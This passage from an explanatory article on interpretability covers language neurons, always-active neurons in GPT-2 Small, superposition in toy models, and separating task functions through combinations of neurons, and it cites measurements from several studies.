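Many of the language neurons had an AUC of exactly 1, which means perfect separation. Luck is unlikely to explain this, even with only six prompts per language. If scores were random, the six prompts in a given language would take the six highest places in about one of every 25.8 million orderings. Across all the model's neurons, all nine languages and both ends of the ranking, about 0.3 perfect results would be expected by chance.

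Still, Arora and colleagues found no neuron that controls the output language by itself. This is partly because a neuron can identify a language perfectly without much effect on the answer, if it makes a small contribution in that language and none in the others. One perfect separator for Hindi had an average contribution of 24% on Hindi prompts, but the largest among the perfect separators for Spanish was less than 1%. Each prompt and its answer were also in the same language, so the test cannot distinguish neurons for the language of the text from neurons for the language of the answer.

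The researchers also found no obvious single neuron for the relation "opposite of", which is the part of the prompt closest to the task because it stays the same while the language and the word change. The model used neurons for particular languages and meanings to answer, but the relation itself may depend on several neurons, or on attention.

### Names for neurons that are nearly always active

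*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) studies only the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small and names 27 of its 3,072 neurons according to their roles. Seven have labels for linguistic properties, each with a "rate". The last column shows the largest multiple of its overall rate that a neuron could reach on any class of tokens, given that no rate can exceed 100%.

| Label | Rate (%) | Highest possible multiple |
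|---|---|---|
| Clausal continuation | 88.4 | 1.13 |
| Syntactic elaboration | 84.1 | 1.19 |
| Relational embedding | 86.0 | 1.16 |
| Sequential structure | 91.4 | 1.09 |
| Discourse coherence | 81.0 | 1.23 |
| Argument structure | 85.5 | 1.17 |
| Concrete reference | 79.2 | 1.26 |

The rates are the percentages of all tokens on which each neuron fires, so the first neuron's 88.4% does not measure how accurately it recognises the continuation of a clause. Firing on more than 75% of tokens was one of the conditions for selecting these seven neurons. Balogh also counted how many of them fired at each of 204,800 tokens, and those counts imply an average rate of 84%, close to the table's average of 85%.

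Balogh counts a neuron as firing if its activation is more than 0.1 away from zero in either direction. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, can output values as low as about −0.17, so some small negative activations count as firing.

Such broad responses do not support the labels. Someone who ignored the label and always guessed that the first neuron was active would be right 88.4% of the time. The tokens on which the neurons do not fire are more informative. The "concrete reference" neuron can fire at most 1.26 times as often on dates and names as on all tokens, but it fires only 1.8% of the time on "natural" and 3.1% of the time on "social". The label "inactive on certain abstract adjectives" would describe that evidence better.

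As a group, the seven neurons seem to track how predictable the text is. When none of them fires, the layer raises the probability of the correct next token by an average of 0.187. When all seven fire, it lowers that probability by an average of 0.020. Before the layer acts, the model's top prediction has an average probability of 0.057 when none fires and 0.249 when all seven do. These results come from encyclopedia articles, so the pattern may differ in conversation or code.

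Balogh's results are also a reason for caution about gradient scores, which many searches for task neurons use. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh used a gradient method to select the 20 highest-scoring neurons in the layer. On average, 7.3 of these were among the 27 named neurons, and eight neurons appeared in at least 16 of the 20 lists. Setting the selected neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The gradient scores had evidently made neurons with a general influence on the output look like stores of particular facts.

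### How superposition mixes features

Superposition may explain why one neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* studied it in small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. One network stored five features in two dimensions by pointing them towards the corners of a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. To check for a feature, the network measures how far the stored point lies in that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, the five readings are:

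1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest, so the network recovers the right feature, though at reduced strength. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, their directions partly cancel and the readings become:

0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5

The same steps now leave 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for the two features that are present. Storing five features in two dimensions is therefore worthwhile only if they rarely occur together. If each is independently present on 1% of inputs, a given pair occurs together on one input in 10,000.

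Suppose that a neuron's activation is the point's horizontal position, and that feature 1 points along that axis. The neuron then has an activation of 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for feature 2. If feature 1 is a request to judge sentiment and feature 2 is French text, the neuron responds to both. It would look like a task neuron if we compared sentiment prompts with translation prompts, all in English, and like a language neuron if we compared French with English text, without any request. Both comparisons would be sound, but each would miss one of the two features the neuron responds to.

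### Composition can cause the same confusion

A task can also draw on several neurons that each have one clear meaning, which is composition. The living female footballer is one example. The question about Dallas is another, since none of the neurons for Texas, states or capitals has to represent the whole question. Similarly, a model could judge a French review with one neuron for French, another for a favourable tone and a third that promotes the word "Positive".

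Searches for skill neurons and for concept neurons could both select the neuron for tone, as with the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found. The neuron has only one role, and its two labels come from the two search methods.

Two tasks that share a neuron through composition share a feature, but two tasks that share one through superposition may use unrelated features. The overlaps that Han and colleagues measured could include both kinds. One could tell them apart by testing the shared neuron on text outside the two tasks. Under composition, a single description should fit all of the neuron's activations, while under superposition it would need at least two.

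Researchers now disagree about how often superposition causes single neurons in large models to respond to unrelated things. In the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for such mixing. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with hardly any interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the network has later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning extends from one thing to related things until the ends of the chain seem unrelated.

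Shone and Dunlap's results for language models are similar. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, which would cause problems for a search based on averages.

Other measurements suggest that composition is common whatever the outcome of that dispute. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%, the increase Tigges and colleagues had reported for one model when they kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts of the layer that it used. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have more neurons,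 so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Each prediction in a large model therefore seems to draw on many neurons, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

### Functions that separate only in combinations of neurons

Two tasks can use the same neurons and still depend on different combinations of them. For example, one task might depend on the sum of two neurons' activations and another on their difference. If the activations are 3 and 1, the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the sum to 1 and the difference to −1, which disrupts both tasks. But replacing the activations with 1 and −1 changes the sum to 0 but leaves the difference at 2, so it disrupts only the first task.

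Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for such combinations at three levels. The strictest only sorts the existing units into one group for each function and a remainder. The second can rotate the axes before sorting. The third allows any reversible linear change within limits, so it can also stretch the axes and alter the angles between them. To test the groups, the researchers remove each in turn and calculate:

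separation = smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two unintended losses

In one experiment, recurrent networks had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. With the most flexible method, removing the motion group lowered accuracy by 0.364 on motion and 0.036 on colour. Removing the colour group lowered it by 0.314 on colour and 0.026 on motion. The separation, which counts as 0 when negative, is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28.

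The researchers also trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 11 simple tasks. The table compares two unrelated tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Softplus is a smoothed ReLU, and tanh is an S-shaped activation function.

| Level | Separation with softplus | Separation with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Existing units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
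| Flexible linear change | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, ablating single units would suggest that the two tasks have no separate mechanisms, although separate combinations of units exist for them. The softplus network separates the tasks even in its individual units. This fits the idea that an activation function can give single units a special status, and shows that the effect depends on which function is used.

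Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible method could create a separation that the motion and colour networks do not have. When they shuffled the correct answers before the search, the average separation fell from 0.261 to 0.010, so flexibility alone does not explain the result.

They also studied three language models, Pythia 160M, Pythia 410M and GPT-2 XL, with a different test. They averaged the hidden state of the next-to-last layer over all the tokens in a sentence, then looked for one group of dimensions for grammar and another for meaning. If the groups work, the sentences nearest to a given sentence in the grammar group should have the same structure, and those nearest in the meaning group should be paraphrases. The table shows how much better each group is than the other at finding its own kind of match, where 0 means no better and 1 means that the other group never finds it.

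| Model | Grammar, existing dimensions | Grammar, flexible change | Meaning, existing dimensions | Meaning, flexible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

These results concern dimensions of the hidden state, which has no privileged basis. Its existing dimensions are therefore likely to separate grammar from meaning poorly, and their failure to do so is weak evidence about feed-forward neurons. The paper's abstract refers to ablation in language models, but the experiment compared sentences without removing anything, so it does not show that the models use the two groups separately.

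The sentences also allow a simpler explanation of the grammar result. One set of sentences with the same structure includes "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting" and "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing". Both contain "through", "their" and "when". A group of dimensions that responded to those words could match the sentences after averaging over tokens, even if it did not represent their structure.

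Even the most flexible method failed when two tasks shared much of their computation. It could barely separate choosing the stronger of two stimuli from the same task with a delay between the stimuli, with a best result of 0.052 in the softplus networks and 0.000 in the tanh networks. Judging sentiment may similarly share computation with recognising a favourable tone. If the judgement depends on recognising the tone, removing the model's representation of tone must also damage the judgement, whether that representation occupies one neuron or a combination of thousands.
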